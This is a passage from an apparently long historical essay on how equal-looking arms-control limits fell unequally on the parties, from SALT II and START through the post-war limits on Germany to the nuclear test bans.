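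On the second day Ford asked for a limit of 200 on Soviet heavy missiles with MIRVs. Kissinger said that 200 or 300 would make no strategic difference, but that a limit would help politically. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told his colleagues that they would not want more than 200 anyway, according to the State Department's record. Brezhnev and Gromyko insisted on keeping the right to exceed that number, and the limit was dropped. Kissinger offered to bet that they would never use the right, but by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, heavy missiles with up to ten warheads each.

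The two governments put the result in writing that December. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* bases the new agreement on "the principle of equality and equal security", a favourite Soviet phrase. Each side would be "free to determine the composition" of its 2,400, except that neither could build new land-based launchers.

### Who had to cut under SALT II

Turning the outline into a treaty took more than four years. The Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) traces most of the delay to disputes over how to count cruise missiles and whether the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, was an intercontinental weapon. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter proposed deeper cuts, which the Soviet government rejected as inconsistent with the Vladivostok outline. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

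Article III is the core of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project). It limits each party to a combined total of 2,400 ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1 January 1981. Its third paragraph gives each party "the right to determine the composition of these aggregates", but Article V sets lower ceilings within the total.

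Both governments declared their forces on the day of the signing. The table compares those declarations with the ceilings. A minus sign marks weapons that a party would have had to remove, and a plus sign marks room to add.

| What the ceiling covers | Ceiling for each | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 | American change | Soviet change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers and heavy bombers, at first | 2,400 | 2,283 | 2,504 | +117 | −104 |
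| The same, from 1981 | 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 | −33 | −254 |
| Missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 | +271 | +568 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 | +154 | +448 |
| Land-based missiles with MIRVs | 820 | 550 | 608 | +270 | +212 |

The same ceiling would have required the Soviet Union to give up nearly eight times as many weapons as the United States. Article VI counted weapons in storage as well as those in service, so both countries could have met part of the cut with old equipment. In return for giving up part of its lead in total numbers, the Soviet Union would have gained the right to catch up in the more advanced missiles with MIRVs, of which it had 294 fewer than the United States.

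Freedom to mix mattered because the two forces were so different. Bombers made up a quarter of the American total and only 6 percent of the Soviet one, while most Soviet launchers were on land. A single total let each country keep the kind of force it had, whereas equal limits for each type would have forced both to rebuild their forces. For example, a bomber limit at the Soviet level would have required the United States to give up 417 aircraft, and a limit on land-based launchers at the American level would have required the Soviet Union to give up 344.

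### What the ceilings left out

The equal ceilings left several inequalities in place, the largest in heavy ICBMs. Article IV barred both parties from building new fixed launchers and from converting launchers for light missiles to hold modern heavy ones. This rule applied to both parties but affected them unequally, because only the Soviet Union had modern heavy missiles, and it kept them.

The Backfire stayed outside the ceiling as well. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the aircraft was a medium-range bomber. He promised not to give it intercontinental range, even by refuelling it in flight, and not to raise production, which he put at no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these promises. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could still have built almost 200 more by the end of 1985, when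 the treaty was due to expire. Brezhnev's statement was public, unlike the letter he had wanted from Ford, and the Senate could judge it together with the treaty.

The omissions that favored the United States were American forward-based aircraft and the British and French nuclear forces. Brezhnev's government had complained about both since 1972 but signed a treaty that left them out. No formula ties these omissions to the Soviet heavy missiles and the Backfire bomber, but each government could tell its critics that it had exemptions to match the other's.

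SALT II's equal ceilings did not satisfy its American critics. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), one side of the debate praises the treaty as the first to put equal ceilings on both arsenals, while the other calls it equal only in appearance and a failure by Jackson's standard. Jackson agreed with the second view. The treaty met his demand for equal numbers of launchers but not his demand for an allowance for throw-weight. Equal numbers were necessary to win Senate support, but they were not sufficient.

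The Senate never voted on SALT II. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked it to postpone the debate, but both governments promised to observe the limits anyway. President Ronald Reagan later accused the Soviet Union of violations, and in May 1986 he announced that the SALT limits would no longer guide American decisions. By then the informal arrangement had lasted five months past the treaty's planned term. Reagan still promised not to deploy more strategic launchers and bombers than the Soviet Union had.

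The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set the simplest equal ceiling, zero. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To reach this shared limit, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. Because neither side kept any missiles in the category, they had no mix of forces to argue over and critics had no ratio to compare. The ban did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States was strong, or British and French forces. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

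### START I and the meaning of stability

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, again set equal ceilings of 1,600 launchers and bombers and 6,000 warheads each. Its preamble lists strengthening "strategic stability" as a shared interest. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in 1961 described a nuclear balance as stable when neither side has much to gain by striking first, because the other could absorb the attack and retaliate. Historians have mostly read START I as a joint step towards that condition, but Cameron, a historian at the University of Oslo, argues that the United States used the phrase "strategic stability" to justify a treaty that favoured its own forces.

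His argument depends on where each country kept its warheads. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs and 20 percent on submarines, while the United States had 24 percent on ICBMs and 50 percent on submarines. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, so their owner may feel pressure to fire them before an enemy destroys them. Submarines at sea are much safer from attack. A rule against the most dangerous land-based missiles could therefore sound neutral and still fall almost entirely on the Soviet Union.

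Reagan's first proposal, in 1982, would have cut both sides' ballistic missile warheads to equal levels and allowed no more than half of them on ICBMs. In 1980, the Soviet Union had about 79 percent of its missile warheads on land and the United States about 32 percent, so the ICBM limit would have constrained only the Soviet Union. The United States also asked for a 50 percent cut in Soviet throw-weight, to a level that American forces were already below. Soviet analysts concluded that such limits would destroy the structure of their forces and leave the American structure intact. American officials privately agreed. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

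After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Soviet negotiators accepted the totals of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, but they rejected separate limits on each type of weapon and asked for freedom to mix types within the totals. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had already agreed at Reykjavik to halve the SS-18 force from 308 missiles to 154. By December 1987 his government had also accepted limits of 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs and 4,900 on all ballistic missiles. Both limits applied to both parties, but the United States had no heavy ICBMs to cut. No separate limit covered submarine missiles, so the United States could also move more of its warheads to sea.

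The rules for counting bomber warheads also helped the United States. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. The next table shows how the treaty counted bombers with those missiles, up to a fixed number of aircraft.

| Bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles that one bomber could carry | 20 | 16 |
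| Warheads counted for each bomber | 10 | 8 |
| Number of bombers under this rule | 150 | 180 |
| Total warheads counted | 1,500 | 1,440 |
| Total missiles they could carry | 3,000 | 2,880 |

The two sides' limits were almost equal on paper, and the Soviet Union received 30 extra bombers because its bombers carried smaller loads. But it could not afford to use its full allowance, and a Soviet internal analysis projected that it would deploy only about 1,600 of these missiles, just over half the number the United States planned. The analysis estimated that under the shared ceiling of 6,000 warheads, the United States could deploy 8,336 and the Soviet Union 7,380. American officials privately expected a wider gap, of 9,500 to about 7,000.

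Cameron compares the final treaty with both sides' positions of 1985 on five issues. He scores three as American wins: the special cuts in heavy missiles, the lenient rules for air-launched cruise missiles, and the absence of any new limit on missile defence. The compromise on sea-launched cruise missiles somewhat favoured the United States, because the limit of 880 came without inspections. The one Soviet win was the right to keep mobile ICBMs, which are harder to find than missiles in silos. But rules on where they could be based made them easier to track.

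Gorbachev knew the bargain was lopsided and complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". He accepted it partly because he thought small advantages meant little when either country could destroy the other. He also needed lower military spending and, by 1991, Western financial help. Yet at the signing summit in Moscow he described strategic stability in terms of "military parity" and "equality". In Cameron's view, this language let him save face at home and with the Americans.

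The account is more convincing about who gave ground than about what the language achieved. Counting concessions from opening positions can mislead, because a government that opens with a more extreme demand has further to retreat. The Soviet Union began by asking for a complete ban on long-range air-launched cruise missiles. Soviet officials also wanted some of the changes they conceded. Cameron reports that foreign ministry experts thought the heavy silo-based missiles too vulnerable and hoped to shift the force towards submarines, bombers and mobile missiles. That gives some support to the older view, held by both American and Russian specialists, that the talks produced a better common understanding of stability.

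Cameron ends by calling strategic stability "rhetorical window dressing" that had little independent effect on the outcome. That is hard to reconcile with his opening claim that the United States used the concept to tip the nuclear balance. Both claims can hold only if the concept just made the terms easier to defend, first to an American public worried about nuclear war and later to Gorbachev's audiences. The Soviet Union's economic weakness decided most of the terms.

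### The end of New START

Later treaties kept equal ceilings and many of the same omissions. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993, would have banned all land-based missiles with MIRVs while allowing them on submarines. Russia renounced it after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers and bombers (Devyatkin 2026). Cameron notes that New START again counted bomber weapons leniently and did not limit missile defence.

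Russia later suspended its participation in New START but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for one more year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The United States had not officially replied when the podcast *The Trialogue* discussed the offer, shortly before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. New START was the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces. Unless a new treaty replaces it, each country can exceed its old ceiling without breaking any agreement.

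## Limits on Germany written as rules for Europe, 1951 to 1992

The superpowers could settle on equal ceilings because each wanted to limit the other. In Western Europe after the Second World War, governments mostly wanted to limit Germany, and at first they did so openly. The United States, Britain and France occupied the western part of the country, banned its arms industry and capped its steel output (at 11.1 million tons a year from 1949). By 1950 they also wanted West German soldiers to help defend Europe against the Soviet Union, and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, asked for equal treatment in return. The arms limits in the 1919 Treaty of Versailles had bound only Germany, although the preamble presented them as a first step towards general disarmament, and Germany had repudiated them. The Western governments therefore looked for ways to keep some limits without naming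 Germany.

### Pooling coal and steel

In April 1949 six governments set up an International Authority to supervise the mines and steelworks of the Ruhr, which had armed Germany in both world wars. According to CVCE's *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949), the governments wanted to keep the region's resources from being used for aggression again and to give other countries fair access to its coal, coke and steel.

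A 1948 draft published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian gave three votes each to the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and one each to Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. But the powers that ran the Ruhr's economy, then the United States and Britain, would cast Germany's votes until the occupying powers decided otherwise. Germany's three votes and their own six would have given them nine of the fifteen, enough to decide alone how much coal and steel Germany could keep.

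In November 1949 the West German government, which had only an observer at the Authority, promised to apply for membership. The clause containing this promise, reprinted in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1951), ruled out special conditions for West Germany's entry. Membership would give it a voice in a body that controlled only German industry.

In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under one High Authority. Its decisions would "bind France, Germany and other member countries" (Congreso de los Diputados, *Declaracion Schuman*). The Authority would also secure supplies for the French and German markets on identical terms. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* in April 1951. Article 4 abolished duties and quotas on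 coal and steel traded between them.

This method, *pooling*, puts every member's industry or forces under a common authority. Schuman's version kept much of what France had wanted from the Ruhr Authority. A German government could no longer reserve Ruhr coal for German steelworks, and the rule burdened Germany more than France because French steelworks depended on coke from the Ruhr. In return, the Allies dropped the ceiling on German steel. The governments behind the Ruhr Authority also agreed to close it once the new treaty was in force, as Tractatenblad (1953) records.

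The countries that had controlled Germany also gave up some control. The French government lost the power to protect its own steel industry, and Britain and the United States, which had seats on the Ruhr Authority, had none in the European Coal and Steel Community.

### Strategically exposed areas

The bans on German weapons were harder to reword. In 1951 the Allies were still drafting an agreement that listed what Germany could not make, from atomic weapons to grenades (reproduced on the archive site hkintexts, 1951). Under guidelines on the same site, the occupation authorities were to allow no exceptions for certain items until the governments concerned decided otherwise.

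France proposed pooling armies as well. On 27 May 1952 the six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, with common forces, a common budget and a nine-member executive, the Commissariat. Article 6 states that the treaty "does not involve any discrimination among the member States" (U.S. Senate, *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community*, 1952, unofficial translation).

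Several articles of the European Defence Community treaty nonetheless affected West Germany more than other members. Article 9 barred every member from keeping a national army, but Article 10 made an exception for forces that defended territories outside Europe. This would let France keep some troops of its own, but not West Germany, which had no such territories.

Article 107 banned all six countries from making, importing or exporting military equipment without a licence from the Commissariat. The ban covered everything from machine guns to warships. The Commissariat had to license whatever the members needed for their forces outside the Community, which again helped France. The strictest rule applied to a second list of weapons, which the Commissariat could license in "strategically exposed areas" only if the Community's Council of Ministers agreed unanimously. A British government paper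 held by the National Security Archive in Washington gives this list as atomic, biological and chemical weapons, long-range and guided missiles, influence mines (which a passing ship sets off without touching them), larger warships and military aircraft.

Article 107 did not specify where the exposed areas were. In a secret memorandum of May 1952, UK Cabinet's *Germany* (1952), the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, wrote "i.e., Germany" after the phrase. The geographical argument had a real basis, since a Soviet invasion would reach West German factories first. But Eden also gave a reason for keeping short-range guided missiles on the strict list that concerned Germany itself, regardless of where the factories were. He worried that Germans who learned to make these missiles might soon be able to make long-range ones.

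Adenauer wanted the right to build those short-range missiles for air defence, and the American government supported him. The final treaty let the Commissariat license the anti-aircraft type, but only in places the member governments had agreed on and with a permanent inspector at the plant.

Since the treaty did not name Germany, the other governments wanted a document that did. In February 1952 Adenauer and the American, British and French foreign ministers agreed the text of a letter (Office of the Historian, *Paper Agreed Upon by Secretary of State Acheson, Foreign Secretary Eden*, 1952). In it the German government accepted that Germany was in an exposed position and said it would "not consider it a case of discrimination" if the Commissariat ordered the listed weapons from German plants only on the Council's instructions. Adenauer attached the condition that German units receive such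 weapons on the same terms as other units if their tasks required them.

Adenauer's letter resembles the one Brezhnev later wanted from Ford, but it was not kept secret from legislators. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives received the exchange of letters on Article 107 along with the treaty. Politicians could cite Article 6 in Germany and the letter elsewhere.

The French National Assembly rejected the European Defence Community treaty on 30 August 1954. France had proposed the Community to keep German soldiers under control, but equal rules would have put most of the French army under the same control for fifty years. Many deputies had accepted pooling for steel but opposed it for the army, and they also objected to German rearmament.

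### Adenauer's declaration

Nine foreign ministers met in London from 28 September to 3 October 1954 to find a replacement. They planned to bring West Germany into NATO and into the Brussels Treaty, a 1948 defence pact that they would turn into the Western European Union (WEU). Neither body had a supranational executive that could license arms factories, so the ministers had to agree on the limits themselves.

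The talks began with the exposed areas. Pierre Mendès-France, the French prime minister, said that these need not cover all of Germany and need not be confined to it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegraphic Summary by the United States Delegation* (1954). Adenauer asked whether Germany was to supply soldiers but have no arms factories, and said this would give the soldiers an "uncanny feeling". Two days later the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, complained that everyone had accepted the principle of exposed areas but nobody could agree on a definition, according to the Office of the Historian.

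The British paper in the National Security Archive explains that this was because no other country wanted any of its own territory on the list. In 1952 the members had left the areas undefined, so only Germany had to admit to being in one. Once the ministers tried to map them, the rule could look general only if another government agreed to include some of its own territory.

Spaak suggested a truly general rule, under which all the continental members would give up atomic, biological and chemical weapons unless the new organisation authorised them. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg were ready to renounce these weapons, but France wanted to remain free to make all of them. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, proposed that Germany alone promise not to make the weapons on the 1952 list, because the French parliament would require it.

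Adenauer then offered to renounce the manufacture of atomic, biological and chemical weapons. He told the conference that he was doing so "quite voluntarily" and not because of exposed zones. The British paper judged that he got around the problem by openly accepting discrimination in practice. Dulles had asked for much the same thing the day before, so the offer was less spontaneous than Adenauer made it sound. A newsreel, Learning on Screen's *German Arms; 9 Powers Agree*, told British cinema audiences that Mendès-France had "insisted on certain restrictions". It presented the limit as a French condition rather than Adenauer's free choice, and each version suited its own audience.

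The ministers attached his declaration to a protocol they signed in Paris on 23 October 1954. In the first two articles of the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (German History in Documents and Images, 1954), the WEU's members "take note of and record their agreement with" what Germany had undertaken. The table compares the declaration with the two earlier versions of the limit.

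| | Allied controls, 1951 | Defence Community treaty, 1952 | German declaration, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the text restricts | Germany | All six members, more strictly in "exposed areas" | Germany, in its own words |
| Who could permit atomic, biological and chemical weapons | The Allied governments | The six ministers, unanimously | Nobody, since it sets out no procedure |
| Who could permit guided missiles and larger warships | The Allied governments | The six ministers, unanimously | Two-thirds of the WEU's Council, if NATO's supreme commander recommended it and Germany asked |

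Germany accepted a stricter ban on the first group of weapons in 1954 than in 1952, but it won considerably looser terms on the second. The WEU had seven members, and five votes were enough to relax a limit, so France could no longer block a change alone. The list was also shorter. The only aircraft it covered were strategic bombers, whereas the 1952 list had covered military aircraft in general. It also exempted the anti-aircraft missiles that Adenauer had wanted, up to 2 metres long and with a range of 32 kilometres.

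Adenauer could present a ban that he declared himself as a sovereign decision at home, although it restricted German factory owners just as an Allied ban would have. In the talks on ending the occupation, his delegation also preferred a declaration by the three powers, perhaps with a German undertaking, to a new convention, according to the Office of the Historian.

A state that declares its own limits has a large say in their wording, which is a drawback for the other side. Adenauer's promise covered manufacture "in its territory", which on its face left Germany free to build the weapons abroad or buy them. British officials who later studied the question could not find out why the phrase was there, because the working group that drafted it seems to have kept no records. They were not very worried, because under other WEU and NATO rules no German force could acquire nuclear weapons from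 abroad without the unanimous consent of one organisation or the other.

The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* reports that into the 1960s American officials wondered whether Adenauer's successors would keep Germany's promise, which probably increased their interest in a binding non-proliferation treaty. In July 1962 the US embassy in Bonn found no deliberate German intention to build nuclear weapons. That September President Kennedy told the British defence minister that the United States might have to withdraw its troops from Europe if Germany started a weapons programme. Germany kept its promise, but it depended on those troops, so its record is weak evidence of how well a self-declared limit would work without such pressure.

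### Limits for the other members

The 1954 protocols also limited Germany's partners, at least on paper, by setting a maximum for the forces each continental member would assign to NATO. Germany's maximum of twelve divisions and 1,350 aircraft came from the Defence Community plan. On 21 October, according to the Office of the Historian, Adenauer objected to a draft table that gave France and Italy considerably more troops than Germany. He proposed manpower ceilings of 585,000 for France and 500,000 for Germany. Mendès-France asked him to drop the idea. Eden suggested holding Germany to its 1952 level and the others to the figures in NATO's latest annual review, so every country would have a limit, though Germany's would come from a different source.

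Article 3 of the protocol on armaments applied to members that had not given up atomic, biological or chemical weapons. Once such a member began producing these weapons on the European mainland, the WEU's Council would decide by majority vote how many it could keep there. The rule did not cover weapons stored in Britain, and in practice it affected only France. By December 1968, France had had nuclear weapons in service for about four years, yet a British minister told the House of Commons that month that the WEU's control agency did not "at present engage in control activities in respect of atomic weapons" (Hansard, 1968). The general rule had made the bargain look more even in 1954, but the members did not enforce it against France.

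### The 370,000 limit

When the two German states prepared to unite in 1990, the Soviet Union wanted a cap on the new country's army. West Germany alone had nearly half a million troops. Its government was willing to reduce that number but did not want the peace settlement to limit only Germany.

On 30 August 1990, at the Vienna negotiations on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), West Germany committed to reducing the armed forces of a united Germany to 370,000 personnel within three to four years, with no more than 345,000 in the ground and air forces. The government called this a German contribution to disarmament in Europe and said it assumed that the other participants would limit their own troops in later talks.

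Two weeks later the two German states and the four wartime Allies signed the settlement. Article 3 of the *Two-Plus-Four Treaty on Germany* (1990), published by German History in Documents and Images, quotes the Vienna statement in full, and the Four Powers only "take note" of it. An earlier draft, published by the Swiss document series Dodis, already had the same arrangement. Germany's partners had gone further in 1954, when they recorded their agreement with its declaration. Because the Four Powers only took note in 1990, the text contains no demand from anyone that Germany limit its army.

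The Soviet Union still had leverage, because Article 4 ties the departure of Soviet troops from eastern Germany, due by the end of 1994, to Germany's carrying out its troop reduction. Germany therefore had a strong reason to keep to its limit.

Article 3 also repeated and widened the renunciation of 1954, which had covered only manufacture on West German territory. Both German governments gave up the manufacture, possession and control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with no territorial limit. Article 5 was less tactful in form, because it bars foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany and no other part of Europe accepted the same rule.

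### Troop limits for other states

Most of the other participants followed. In July 1992, at Helsinki, 29 states signed the CFE-1A agreement. Each declared a ceiling for its land-based troops between the Atlantic and the Urals, except Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova, whose entries were left blank. The ceilings were to take effect 40 months after the main CFE Treaty entered into force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces* lists the numbers. These were the nine highest.

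| State | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Russia | 1,450,000 |
| Turkey | 530,000 |
| Ukraine | 450,000 |
| Germany | 345,000 |
| France | 325,000 |
| Italy | 315,000 |
| Spain | 300,000 |
| United Kingdom | 260,000 |
| United States (in Europe) | 250,000 |

Germany's entry is the same 345,000 that it had announced in Vienna in 1990, when it was the only country with a figure. In the 1992 list, which is alphabetical, Germany appears among the other countries, with a higher figure than France or Britain.

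The list gave Germany most of what its government had asked for, because other states accepted limits too, but it did not make Germany's position identical to its neighbours'. According to the OSCE, the security organisation to which these states belong, CFE-1A is binding politically but not legally. A state that wants a higher ceiling notifies the others and gives its reasons. The new number takes effect after 42 days unless someone objects, and an objection leads only to a conference. Germany's limit of 370,000 is in a ratified treaty with no procedure for raising it. It also covers the navy, which CFE-1A mostly leaves out. The other states chose their numbers freely, while Germany announced its own in the middle of a negotiation over its unification.

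### Equal blocs and the end of the Warsaw Pact

The main *CFE Treaty*, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, limited weapons instead of troops. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks in Europe and also set equal limits on their armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

The two alliances had published very different tank counts before the talks. In November 1988, NATO put the Pact's tanks at about 51,500 and its own at 16,400. In January 1989, the Pact put its own at about 59,500 and NATO's at 30,700.

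| Whose count | Cut needed by the Pact to reach 20,000 tanks | Cut needed by NATO |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's | 31,500 | None, with room for 3,600 more |
| The Pact's | 39,500 | 10,700 |

On either count, the equal ceiling required far larger cuts from the East, as the INF Treaty's zero had done. The earlier Vienna talks had stalled over the starting count, but this time the Pact published figures showing that it had almost 29,000 more tanks than NATO. An encyclopedia article, also called *CFE Treaty*, credits Gorbachev's change of foreign policy for making the agreement possible. The wording had little to do with it, since NATO had also asked for an equal ceiling in the 1970s. The Soviet army also reduced the cuts it had to make by moving thousands of tanks east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area, before the official count.

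Another rule limited every country to about a third of the total, or 13,300 tanks, but only the Soviet Union had that many in Europe.

The treaty's balance depended on there being two alliances. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, a year before the treaty took effect, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. In May 1992, the eight successor states with territory in the treaty's area divided the Soviet allowance among themselves. Russia's share was 6,400 tanks, while NATO could still have 20,000, a ratio of about 3 to 1 under a treaty meant to keep the two sides equal. The tanks of Russia's former allies still counted in Russia's group, although some of those countries were trying to join NATO.

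Jörg Wallner judges in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* that CFE and CFE-1A were largely ineffective against the new conflicts of the 1990s, many of them ethnic or religious. That criticism is fair for those wars, but the CFE Treaty did remove the Eastern lead in tanks, as intended. CFE-1A aged better than the CFE Treaty in one respect, because it set limits for each state regardless of alliances.

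In 1996 the parties to the CFE Treaty took several Russian districts and one Ukrainian district out of the zone with the tightest limits, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They later negotiated a version of the treaty for a Europe without the Warsaw Pact, but NATO's members never ratified it, and Russia left the CFE Treaty in November 2023.

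## The nuclear test bans: one rule that costs latecomers more

The limits on Germany were intended to weigh most on Germany. A ban can be just as uneven without that intent if some states have already done most of what it forbids, as happened with nuclear testing. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*, a state's first tests show whether its bomb explodes at all, and later ones check new designs, especially bombs small and light enough for a missile. The state keeps what it learned from its tests even if it never tests again.

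### The 1963 ban and underground testing

In 1954 India became the first country to propose a test ban, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating one in 1958 but could not agree on how to verify it. In August 1963 they settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing state's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

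The exception suited the three signatories because all of them could already test underground (Britain used the American site in Nevada). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) counts 1,054 American tests between 1945 and 1992. Of these, 928 were in Nevada, and only 100 of those were in the atmosphere. After the treaty, the American programme continued underground.

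A newcomer would have found the exception for underground tests harder to use. An underground test needs a deep shaft or tunnel, a reliable seal, and instruments that can record the explosion before it destroys them. China exploded its first bomb on a tower in October 1964 and did not test underground until 1969. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks President Kennedy wanted limits on testing partly because new nuclear powers could hardly develop powerful missile warheads without tests.

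China's government attacked the treaty on 31 July 1963, five days before the signing. A week later its ambassador in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, repeated the argument to his American counterpart. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) records him as saying that the nuclear powers could use the treaty to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly". He said it legalised American underground tests and weapons production while "binding hands of peace-loving countries". He also complained that a few powers had settled the matter without China, and that Kennedy's speech about the treaty had described countries as "stable or unstable, responsible or irresponsible", a ranking the treaty itself did not make.

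The July statement, summarised in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, proposed ending all tests, including underground ones, destroying all nuclear weapons and closing all military bases abroad. These rules also applied equally to every country, but they would have required China to give up almost nothing, since it had no nuclear weapons yet. Each side proposed an equal rule that burdened the other, as also happened at the troop talks in Vienna a decade later.

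The Soviet government replied in August, in a statement reported by Papers Past, that the United States had been free to test underground before the treaty too, "so nothing new has occurred", and that the Soviet Union kept the same freedom. Both points were true, but they did not answer China's complaint, because the freedom to test underground was most useful to states that already knew how to do it.

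France, which had tested since 1960, also refused to join. President Charles de Gaulle argued that the treaty left the existing arsenals untouched and that France would go on building its own. Because a treaty binds only the states that join it, France and China could both keep testing in the atmosphere. France did so until 1974 and China until 1980. The 1963 ban therefore did little to slow the two latecomers, which had the most to lose from it.

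### The 150-kiloton threshold of 1974

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground tests of more than 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The same limit applied to both countries, and any test below it remained legal. Later proposals to cap the size of AI training runs take the same form.

This threshold constrained the leading states. In 1971 the United States had exploded a bomb of about 5 megatons underground, more than 30 times the new limit. India's first test, in May 1974, was less than a tenth of the limit, so a new nuclear state could have kept testing under the threshold for years. China never joined, and in 1992 it exploded a bomb several times larger than the limit.

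The limit was a modest constraint even for the two superpowers. They had already tested their largest warheads at full power, and could still test smaller ones, or parts of large ones, below 150 kilotons. They mainly gave up the chance to test new high-yield designs at full power.

The limit on explosive force was also hard to check. Foreign observers estimated the force of a test from the shock waves it sent through the ground, but the same explosion produces different signals in different rock. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the US and Soviet governments had measured explosions at each other's test sites.

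### Who had tested by 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, forbids nuclear explosions of any size anywhere. The next table shows how much nuclear testing each state had done by then. The bomb counts for the United States, the Soviet Union, France and China come from *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*. The American figure is higher than the official 1,054 tests because some tests set off more than one bomb.

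| State | First test | Last test before the treaty | Bombs exploded (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1992 | 1,150 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1990 | 960 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1991 | 45 |
| France | 1960 | January 1996 | 210 |
| China | 1964 | July 1996 | 45 |
| India | 1974 | 1974 | 1 |

India had not tested for 22 years. But France and China said during the negotiations that they needed some final tests, according to *30 years later* (2026), a history by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. France finished its series eight months before the signing. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day.

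That summer, China's government called for a "fair, reasonable and verifiable" ban in a statement circulated at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. It signed in September, immediately after the United States. The simplest explanation for its change of position since 1963 is the 45 tests it had conducted, although it may also have wanted to look responsible. China still had far less test experience than the United States, but it no longer needed an explosion to find out whether its basic designs worked.

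### Weapons work without explosions

In 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered a programme to keep American warheads reliable without testing them. Its scientists use computers to calculate how a warhead will behave as its materials age or when engineers replace a part. They also run *subcritical* experiments, which use nuclear material but produce no self-sustaining chain reaction and therefore no nuclear explosion. The CTBT allows these. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States carried out 34 between the start of its moratorium in 1992 and May 2024, and officials planned to reach three a year by 2030.

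Old test results matter because a computer model of an explosion can be wrong in ways its designers don't notice. Scientists can run the model on a past test, compare its output with the recorded measurements, and correct it. A state with a thousand records can do this for many designs and conditions. With only India's single test, scientists could adjust a model until it matched that result and still not know whether it would predict the next one.

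AFSA's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* reports that the method has worked well enough for the directors of the American weapons laboratories to certify the arsenal every year since 1996. It is also expensive. For 2026 the government requested $4.2 billion for the part of the weapons budget that pays for this research, $1.1 billion more than the year before. A latecomer would need the money and the computers as well as the missing data.

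### India's objections in Geneva

India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, brought three working papers to the 1996 session. According to the Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, the papers proposed tying the treaty to a timetable for nuclear disarmament and adding explicit language against advanced new weapons. Non-nuclear states had long sought a test ban from the nuclear powers as one step towards disarmament, and India did not want those powers to treat it as the last step.

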